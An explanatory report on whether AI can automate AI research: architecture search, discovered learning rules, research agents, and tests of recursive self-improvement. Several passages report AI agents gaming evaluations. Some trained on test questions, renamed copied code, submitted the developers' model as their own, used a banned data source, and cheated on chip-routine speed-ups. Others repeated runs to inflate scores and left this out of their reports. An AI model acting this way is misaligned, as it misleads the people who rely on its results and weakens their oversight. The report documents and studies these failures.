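NVIDIA has since applied search to much larger models. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes how people define several versions of each layer that use fewer resources, a program estimates how much each would reduce accuracy, and an optimiser picks one version per layer within limits on speed and memory. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) used another search to shrink a model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion.

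The searches also now take very little compute. *DASH* (2026) uses blending like that in DARTS to combine full and linear attention within minutes on one GPU, and its models beat Jet-Nemotron at retrieving information from long texts. For narrow choices like this, automated search is now plainly better than placing the layers by hand.

### Language models as designers

In the searches described so far, people had to list the options in advance. A language model can write code for a layer that nobody listed. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, a system that works this way. One agent proposes a change to an earlier design and writes the code, drawing on past results and on notes from about 100 papers by human researchers. A second agent trains the new model, and a third analyses the result for the next round.

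People chose the problem, which was to improve DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. They also wrote the formula for the score:

score = ⅓ (gain in training loss + gain on benchmarks + a language model's rating).

The formula limits how much the first two terms can grow. The rating covers qualities such as novelty and elegance.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights, and 105 of them beat the human designs in the comparison. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.0% across 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design they tested.

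The paper's first title called this an "AlphaGo moment". Sceptical readers suspected that the winners had mostly been lucky, and the final results give some grounds for that suspicion. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points lower than DeltaNet in Xu and colleagues' comparison, although Gu and colleagues had found Gated DeltaNet better in all four areas they tested. Since a design that did better in one comparison can score 0.6 points worse in another, a gain of one point isn't very secure.

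The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests that guided the search, but by only 0.29 on six held-out tests. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the slower designs got more computing time. With equal time, some of the gain might disappear.

Xu and colleagues report that the number of successful designs rose almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. Each design only had to beat the same fixed rivals, and three-quarters of the first experiments beat DeltaNet. The result therefore doesn't answer Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find, because that argument is about how much work it takes to beat the best design so far.

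ASI-Arch also relied heavily on human ideas. A language model sorted the parts of each design by origin and traced about half to the human papers. It classed 10% of the parts as original, and only 7% of those in the 105 winners. However, lessons from the winners did improve three other families of models, by about two points in one and much less in the other two. A follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), applied a similar method to training data and training algorithms as well as architectures.

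In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 11 agents combine existing building blocks in models with only millions of weights, then enlarged the best designs. At a billion weights, the best two beat the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2 by 2.4% and 3.8% on various tasks. When agents had to write new attention mechanisms, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two tests. This fits earlier work, in which machines were better at arranging known parts than at inventing new ones.

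*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these studies. The researchers gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems, and allowed them 80 attempts to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. People chose which part of the model the agents could change, the limit on training time, and the score, which combined text prediction, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. Every candidate received the same training computation, so a slower design trained on less text.

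Gated DeltaNet-2 stores what it has read in a table of numbers. The winning design adds a short list for information that is useful whatever the model looks up. When the memory makes a wrong prediction, the model corrects the list first, then uses the table for the remaining error. Four agents contributed to this design, and the last step came from noticing that correcting the table first had made retrieval worse.

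| Test | Human design, 150M weights | Agents' design, 150M | Human design, 1.3B weights | Agents' design, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.9 | 33.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding a planted fact | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

The agents' design was still better after a ninefold increase in model size. Its gain in finding planted facts shrank from 4 points to 0.4, while a slight loss in reasoning became a gain of nearly 2 points. Models in commercial use can be hundreds of times larger, and these results don't show whether the design would still be better at that size.

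Liu and colleagues also tested how much the score mattered. When the agents tried only to improve text prediction, their best design did much better on one of the two prediction tests but worse on the other and on reasoning and retrieval. In another run, agents without special backgrounds made no progress after the 22nd of 80 attempts. Each variant seems to have had only one run, so luck may explain part of these differences.

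### Discovered learning rules

Most developers use Adam or AdamW, two closely related learning rules that people designed. The table lists four attempts to find a rule automatically.

| Result | What people supplied | Score | Tests beyond the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Basic mathematical operations and an empty program | Accuracy on small image tasks | Worked on other small image tasks |
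| VeLO (2022) | The structure of a network that computes each change | Training loss on many small tasks | Struggled with large models and long runs |
| Lion (2023) | AdamW as a starting point | Performance in small training runs | Mixed results on larger models |
| DiscoRL (2025) | The general form of the rule | Rewards in games | Worked well in unfamiliar games |

AutoML-Zero gave its search the most freedom. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google began with empty programs, changed them at random and kept the better ones. The search rediscovered simple neural networks and the standard way of training them, along with some later refinements. This showed that a search could work without most human knowledge, but it found methods that people had known for decades.

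Lion came from a search with a much better starting point. Xiangning Chen and colleagues began with AdamW, evolved it, and simplified the winning program by hand. Leaving out a term that keeps weights small, the result is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · sign(0.9m + 0.1g),

where g is the latest gradient and m is an average of earlier ones. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every weight moves by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, and Chen and colleagues found large savings in training some image models. But in 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned several rules with equal care for language models, and Lion did no better than AdamW. Muon, a newer human design, was faster than both. Even so, the advantage of Muon and similar rules over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times as the models grew from 100 million to 1.2 billion weights. Human discoveries can shrink with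 scale too.

VeLO replaces the formula with a small neural network that computes the change to each weight. Luke Metz and colleagues trained it with about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). They reported that it worked on many tasks without tuning but had trouble with models above about 500 million weights and runs longer than about 200,000 steps. A 2023 evaluation by Fady Rezk and colleagues found that it did need some tuning and wasn't faster than the human-designed rules they tested.

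The best result so far is in reinforcement learning. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one network to determine what game-playing agents learned from their experience, and adjusted that network so that the agents earned higher rewards. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, was developed on 57 Atari games and beat all existing human-designed rules on them. It also beat leading human-designed rules on a set of games not used in the search. A version developed on a wider range of games did even better on unfamiliar ones.

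That is good evidence that a machine can find a better learning rule than people have. People still decided what kinds of prediction the rule could use, and the tests covered games and similar simulated worlds. It is not yet known whether the rule would help train a large language model.

### AlphaEvolve and faster code

AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, can improve almost any program that a computer can score. An engineer supplies a working program and an evaluator, and Gemini models suggest changes.

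In 2025 AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a routine that runs directly on the chips, by 23%. According to Google Cloud, this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Saving 1% of a large training run is worth a lot of money, but it is a small step in AI progress. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for modern models, ordinary progress saves another 1% about every two days.

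Kernels avoid the usual problem with scale because Google measured the saving when it trained its main model. The score is also unusually trustworthy because a faster kernel must still give the right answers. The same is true of AlphaEvolve's better schedule for Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the agent to help design its next AI chips, which will include a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed. The agent also took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improve the model's quality. These are Google DeepMind's own examples, presumably chosen from its successes, and Klarna's speedup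 may be partly because its original code was inefficient.

People still set the limits in such projects. In *ArchAgent* (2026), AlphaEvolve could in principle rewrite any part of a chip simulator, but researchers restricted it to the rules for fast memory. They scored it mainly on how many instructions the simulated chip completed per cycle.

Scores that leave out something important are harder to use. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for the simple function that each unit in a network applies to its input. The search started from a basic function, rediscovered a well-known improvement designed by people, and then found new combinations that also worked well on other tasks. It later produced elaborate functions whose output depended on the whole batch of examples at once. The best balance between a high score and usefulness on other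 tasks had come earlier, so the researchers had good reason not to pick the last design.

### What would settle the question

A fair comparison would give people and automated search the same starting design, computing budget and time. Outsiders would choose the tests and keep them secret until the end. A third method would make random changes within the same search space, to show how much of the gain came from the space. Each side would repeat its search several times, since a single win could be luck.

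The organisers would then train the winning designs at several sizes, from about a billion weights to the size of a leading commercial model, and measure how much computation each saved. If the machine's design saved 30% at every size and the human one saved 10%, the machine's design would be clearly better. If the machine's saving fell from 30% to 3% as the models grew, its design would be good only for small models.

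Even if an automated search clearly outperformed human designers, people would deserve some of the credit if they had chosen a search space full of good designs. The strongest evidence that automated search can do better than people would be a discovery comparable to the transformer, from a search that began with little more than basic operations and a broad goal. Leading developers would then adopt the discovery because it worked better than anything people had designed. No public result comes close to this, though developers may already use discoveries that they haven't published.

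## How well AI agents do machine-learning research

In the architecture searches, people chose which part of a model the program could change and which score it should raise. An AI research agent can do more of a researcher's job, including reading papers, suggesting ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Agents now do better than people on some tasks with a clear score. They have so far done badly at answering open research questions and inventing new methods, although only a few studies have tested this.

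### The research loop

A small project called autoresearch shows how such an agent works. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released it in March 2026. The agent repeats five steps:

1. Read the training code and the earlier results, and propose a change.
2. Edit the code.
3. Train a small language model for a fixed time.
4. Measure how well the model predicts text that it did not train on.
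5. Keep the change if the score improved. Otherwise, go back to the previous version.

In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that made training faster. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. If the changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%, and few people would run 700 experiments by hand for savings that small.

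The check on a larger model was important because the agent kept every change that improved the small model's score. Some of those changes could have helped only by chance, or could have worked only at that size.

Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the family of methods that includes neural architecture search. He replied that the older searches were far weaker, because an agent can write arbitrary code, learn from its past experiments and look things up online. In a later round, he told the agent to look for ideas in a project where people compete to train small models quickly. Using some ideas that came from people, the agent changed parts of the architecture as well as numerical settings, and training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

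Karpathy expects every leading company to work this way, with many agents tuning small models and passing the best changes up to larger ones. He admits that this is much more complex at scale than with his 630 lines of training code, but calls the remaining work "just engineering".

### Tasks with a clear score

Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gives the average results. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

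| Date | Model | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |

A person would need an estimated four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The models have clearly done more than a person can in a working day, but we can't infer from this estimate what a person could do in a month. Speed-ups multiply, so three successive fourfold gains would make the program 64 times as fast, though each would probably be harder to find than the last. The starting program also had a lot of room for improvement, while a leading company's training code has much less, as AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini suggests.

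Training a model to be useful is harder than speeding up a program. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one GPU and ten hours to improve a small model that has only been pre-trained. The agent has to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and health. The paper repeats this for four models with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and compares the results with the versions that the models' developers post-trained and released.

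The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers gained least. With these weights, the formula

share = (agent's score − starting score) / (developers' score − starting score)

gives the agent's average share of the developers' gain across the seven benchmarks. The starting models score 7.5% and the developers' versions 51.1%. Clark reports that the best agents scored between 25% and 28% in April 2026, which is 40% to 47% of the developers' gain. Stronger models have come out since then.

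This comparison is unfair to both sides. The developers usually had far more than ten hours and one GPU, but they had to make a model that was good at many things, while the agent could train for one benchmark at a time. That narrower goal can be enough for the agent to beat the developers. Rank and colleagues report that one agent trained a model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for the developers' version.

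Some of the agents' shortfall comes from a lack of practical know-how. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the habits of experienced engineers into tools and rules for the agent. For example, the agent must check the benchmark's exact format before preparing data, do a short trial run before a long one, and log every attempt.

| Agent | Score without the tools | Share of developers' gain | Score with the tools | Share of developers' gain |
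|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.2% | 36% | 26.9% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% | 11% | 19.6% | 28% |

The weaker model gained more from the tools. Yu and colleagues used a different GPU from the original benchmark, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the April ones. They also removed parts of the toolkit. Without the rules for running the training, GPT-5.4's score on one of the four small models fell from 32.6% to 20.2%, which was lower than its score with no toolkit. The result shows that people can still improve an agent's research a good deal by telling it how they work themselves.

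Agents have also become good at repeating published research when they have the original code. In the CORE-Bench test, an agent has to install the right software, run a paper's code and use the output to answer questions. According to Clark, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

### Work inside the companies

Companies also use agents in their own research. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the work the agent did, because OpenAI doesn't mention this work in its 81-page system card, the report on the model's abilities and risks.

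Clark describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents did safety research. A researcher gave a team of agents a direction, and the agents then searched on their own for better ways to supervise AI systems. They beat a method that people at Anthropic had designed, but they had a score to measure their progress. The experiment was also small, and the result hasn't yet carried over to a production model.

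### Inventing a method

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can invent something that works. Owen and Bye chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They looked for agents that had never seen the SDPO paper, gave each one 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one.

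Only GPT-5.6 Sol made real progress. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after equal training time and counted only changes the rules allowed, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best one. Scores vary from run to run, so this raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The agents' records show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model's weights). Its final report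 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

Newer models let Owen and Bye test whether a lack of ideas was the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and showed signs of remembering it. Astra partly rebuilt SDPO and got the highest score of any agent, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to build it, got several bad results and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble both thinking of a good idea and making one work.

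The test has covered only one invention so far. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it is a human idea that succeeded. Most human researchers would probably fail to match it with the same budget, but nobody has given a group of them the same task. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so Fable 5's result may understate what the company's models could do.

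### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could produce a research paper worth publishing. Salvaggio used this test as evidence that agents do not recognise when an approach has failed. Kirgis's group found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and the team that wrote the paper then graded the agent's answer as they would any other submission. In this "shadow evaluation", the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

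One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for GPUs, and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault that needed human help was a bug in the harness. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, because nine of the eleven who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

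The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, much like their own early ones, but the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, a conclusion the author who graded it called "a huge leap".

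Criticism didn't help much. The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later pointed out. In fifteen rounds, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

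Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness to check whether the earlier harness had caused the mistakes. The new agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The study's main weakness is its small size. Suppose an agent had a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper, which was the median forecast of the twelve collaborators. It would fail twice in a row 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so we can't tell from two rejections whether an agent never succeeds or succeeds fairly often. The consistent pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the two grades. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway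 self-improvement is near, and they have published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation.

### Why the results differ

In the more successful studies, the agents didn't have to judge whether an idea was good because they could rely on a score. Autoresearch could discard 97% of its changes and lose almost nothing. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves whether a weak result came from a bad idea or a bad experiment, and they usually concluded that the idea was bad.

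How well an agent does also depends on how long each experiment takes. An agent that can test an idea in four minutes can make progress even if most of its ideas are bad, but one whose experiments take hours has to choose them carefully and use tests strong enough to give a clear answer.

People chose the problem in all of these tests, but this helped the agents more in some tests than in others. An instruction such as "make this program faster" defines success, whereas a researcher given a question about personas still has to decide which traits to study, what evidence would be convincing and when an answer is interesting enough to publish. The authors criticised the agents most for such decisions.

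Developers can also train agents on tasks that a program can score, using the score as a reward. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion weights that was trained on 5,758 machine-learning tasks. Its medal rate on a benchmark of past data-science competitions rose from 39% to 61%. Nobody has a comparable supply of open research questions with reliable scores for the answers. Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that agents might improve quickly at this kind of research too if AI reviewers became good enough to provide those scores. But their reviewers saw only bad papers, so we don't know whether they would have recognised a good one.

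A clear score also encourages reward hacking. Rank and colleagues found agents training models on the test questions, sometimes after changing the names in copied code. One agent repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the developers' finished version instead. Another noted that the rules banned a data source, then used it hours later. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 suspected violations in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

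By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol honestly reported a negative result in their study but hid its repeated runs in InnovationEval, where it had a number to beat. One run in each study isn't enough to show that the number caused the difference. Still, the difference is a reason to trust high scores only when someone has inspected how the agent got them.

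### How much the missing skills matter

Clark accepts that AI can't yet come up with radically new ideas, but doubts that it needs to. He thinks most progress in AI comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. Agents that can only do the routine work could therefore advance AI, though more slowly than agents with original ideas. Clark thinks there is a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

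Past savings in computation partly support his view, since Genewein and colleagues attribute them largely to many small changes. But routine work also includes deciding which small changes to test at great expense in a large model, and whether to believe the results. If people have to keep making those decisions, that will limit how much the whole process can speed up. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research, which is probably the most important thing for outsiders to find out.

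### A test of whether the gap is closing

Agents are improving on nearly every task with a clear score, so more such results won't add much to what we know about research that lacks one. A better test would begin with about 100 open questions that researchers were about to start work on. Because the questions would be chosen before anyone knew the answers, the test would include projects on which people fail. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations left those out.

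Human teams and agents would work on the same questions with the same computing budget. Experts who hadn't worked on a question would grade the answers without knowing who had produced them. They would also repeat the main experiments to catch results that came from luck or cheating. They would record how long this checking took, because an agent saves little time if checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the research.

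The organisers would repeat the test about every six months with new questions, the newest agent and one older agent. Retesting the older agent would show whether the new questions were easier. If the older agent succeeded on 20 of 100 questions and the newer one on 40, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If people succeeded on half of the questions each time, the gap between agents and people would have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10. If the agents' benchmark scores kept rising while their success on these questions stayed near 20%, they would be getting better at only part of a researcher's job.

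## Whether improved systems become better at improving

AI agents can improve other AI systems when a program can score the result. An intelligence explosion would also require each improved system to be better at finding the next improvement. Researchers seldom measure this ability; they usually measure how well the final system does its tasks.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems. Each claim needs its own evidence.

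| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first one | Scores on held-out tasks, from a grader that doesn't share the faults of the one used in development |
| Accumulation | Gains build up from round to round | A held-out score after each round |
| Repeatability | The process works again from the start | At least two complete runs, each with held-out scores |
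| Better improver | A later improver produces better systems than an earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The later improvers' advantage keeps growing | Swap tests over several generations, with the total cost |

A search program that never changes could satisfy the first three rows, and many useful systems are like this. Only the last two rows concern recursion. A system can satisfy the fourth row without the second, because a later improver may be better than an earlier one even if gains no longer build up.

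### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose an agent proposes 99 changes to a system and none of them makes any difference. The agent keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. Scores vary by luck, so some changes will win. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest yet, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

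If luck in the scores follows a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the first. The agent's records will show steady progress even though the system's ability has not changed.

Held-out tasks remove this illusion if the grader is sound. If the judge used in development overrates long answers, the system will learn to write long answers, and a second judge with half that bias will report half of the false gain, even on new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

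Claims that the improver has gotten better are also hard to test, because in most self-improving systems the improver and the system it works on change together. If any improver would raise system A's score by 0.1 points and system B's by 0.8, then an early improver observed only on A will look one-eighth as good as a later one observed only on B, even though the two are equal. A better improver may also look worse if its system has little left to improve. More runs of the same kind don't help, because the early improver never works on B.

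The swap test solves this by giving both improvers the same job:

1. Make two identical copies of one starting system.
2. Let the earlier improver work on one copy and the later improver on the other, with equal budgets.
3. Test the two resulting systems on held-out tasks.

A system called MetaRSI passed such a test. Its updated improver raised the starting system's score by 7.2 points, almost one and a half times the 4.9-point gain from the original improver. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the next few improvers and find that the advantage kept growing.

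Researchers more often run the whole process twice, once letting the improver change and once keeping it fixed. This tests whether letting the improver change gives better results. But after the first few rounds the two runs are working on different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that the later improver would beat the earlier one on the same system.

### How often researchers run the swap test

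Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers that mention recursive self-improvement, or a close variant of the phrase, in the title or abstract. Their search ended on 17 October 2026 and found 173 papers, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. In 90 of the papers, researchers ran an improving system and described it as recursively self-improving. In 26 of those, they claimed that the system had become better at making improvements.

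| Comparison behind the claim of a better improver | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, equal budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, budgets not stated as equal | 3 |
| Changing improver against a fixed one | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

In three of the four full swap tests, the later improver outperformed the earlier one, and in the fourth the results were mixed. This is some direct evidence that an AI system can become a better improver, but it comes from only a handful of studies. There is even less evidence of compounding. Two of the studies in the second row tried several successive improvers on the same starting system, which is close to the experiment needed to test for compounding, but neither reports that the budgets were equal.

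The evidence for the other claims also has gaps. Only 60% of the 90 studies tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose changes, and only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results properly.

These percentages are probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the first reading, and in a random sample that people checked, the share with properly held-out tests was 45%. The count of swap tests is more reliable, because a person who hadn't seen the earlier classifications checked every claim of a better improver. But a study without a swap test may still have produced a better improver, and the search could not cover companies' unpublished work.

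### Agents that rewrite agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known forerunner of the current systems. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so Zhang and colleagues ran tests instead. Their coding agent edited its own code, and earlier versions stayed in an archive so that new ones could branch off from any of them. The agent's score on a standard test of fixing software bugs rose from 20% to 50%.

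Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent better at programming is also better at reprogramming itself. They found that the process worked better when the agent making the changes could improve than when it stayed fixed. This supports their assumption, but it isn't a swap test.

A newer system, AIDE², rewrites agents that do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to raise, and tries changes until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first:

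1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works on a set of tasks, which include training models, solving programming puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses.
3. A program grades its solutions on data that the inner agent never sees.
4. If the average grade beats the best so far, the rewrite becomes the new starting point.

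Only the harness could improve, because the language models stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. By comparison, an agent developed over two years by engineers at Weco AI scored 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, bringing the total to 13. If those runs were as long as the main one, we would expect 12 or 13 acceptances from the three runs even if every proposal were worthless. Random variation of about 0.03 in each grade could also produce the whole rise in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues therefore used four tests that had played no part in the selection. Higher is better in every row of the table.

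| Test | Starting agent | After 47 proposals | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting one on all four tests, so the improvement was real. The weather result is striking because the selection tasks included nothing similar, but it comes from one task with three attempts per agent.

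The final agent's lead over human engineering is smaller than it first appears in the table. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent, and two years of human work had clearly improved on it in only two of the tests, machine-learning contests and research code. On those two, the final agent was about level with the human-built one. It was far ahead on the others, where the human-built agent was not clearly better than the starting one. Still, matching two years of engineering on those two tests in eight days is a considerable result.

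There is less evidence that the gains kept accumulating. Between the 47th proposal and the end, only the programming-contest score rose by more than chance would easily explain.

An engineer would recognise many of the changes as sensible. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one divided its efforts among five strategies and regularly tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also read a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Another addition was a rule to guard against lucky scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. They say that the final agent is hard to interpret and may contain other ineffective additions.

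The agents also did less reward hacking, although the grade didn't measure it. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up routines that run on AI chips, then put the routines into real training programs to see whether the speed-up remained. The starting agent cheated in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the human-built agent in 15 (39%) and the final agent in 12 (32%), so the improvement on the starting agent is much clearer than the lead over the human-built one. The final agent may cheat less because its prompts always include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score.

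Srikanth and colleagues used the human-built agent as the outer agent throughout the main run, so all seven accepted rewrites came from it. The run therefore shows a fixed improver producing a better product. To find out whether the product was also a better improver, they ran what they call an ignition test, a form of swap test. They took the agent from the 47th proposal as the starting system. That same agent and the human-built one each served as the outer agent trying to improve it, in three runs of 50 proposals each.

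The average grade ended at 0.780 with the new agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 proposals, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but the runs varied too much for this difference to mean much. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say that enough runs to settle it would cost too much. The new agent, which no person had designed for the job, was at least not obviously worse at it.

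### A whole company as the improver

While AIDE² could change only a harness, an AI company can change everything, including the data, the training method and the model that helps do the research. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR look for signs that such changes were speeding up the company's progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

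The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the 1.9 estimate is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

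A faster rise in scores can have different causes. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thinks other causes were probably more important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

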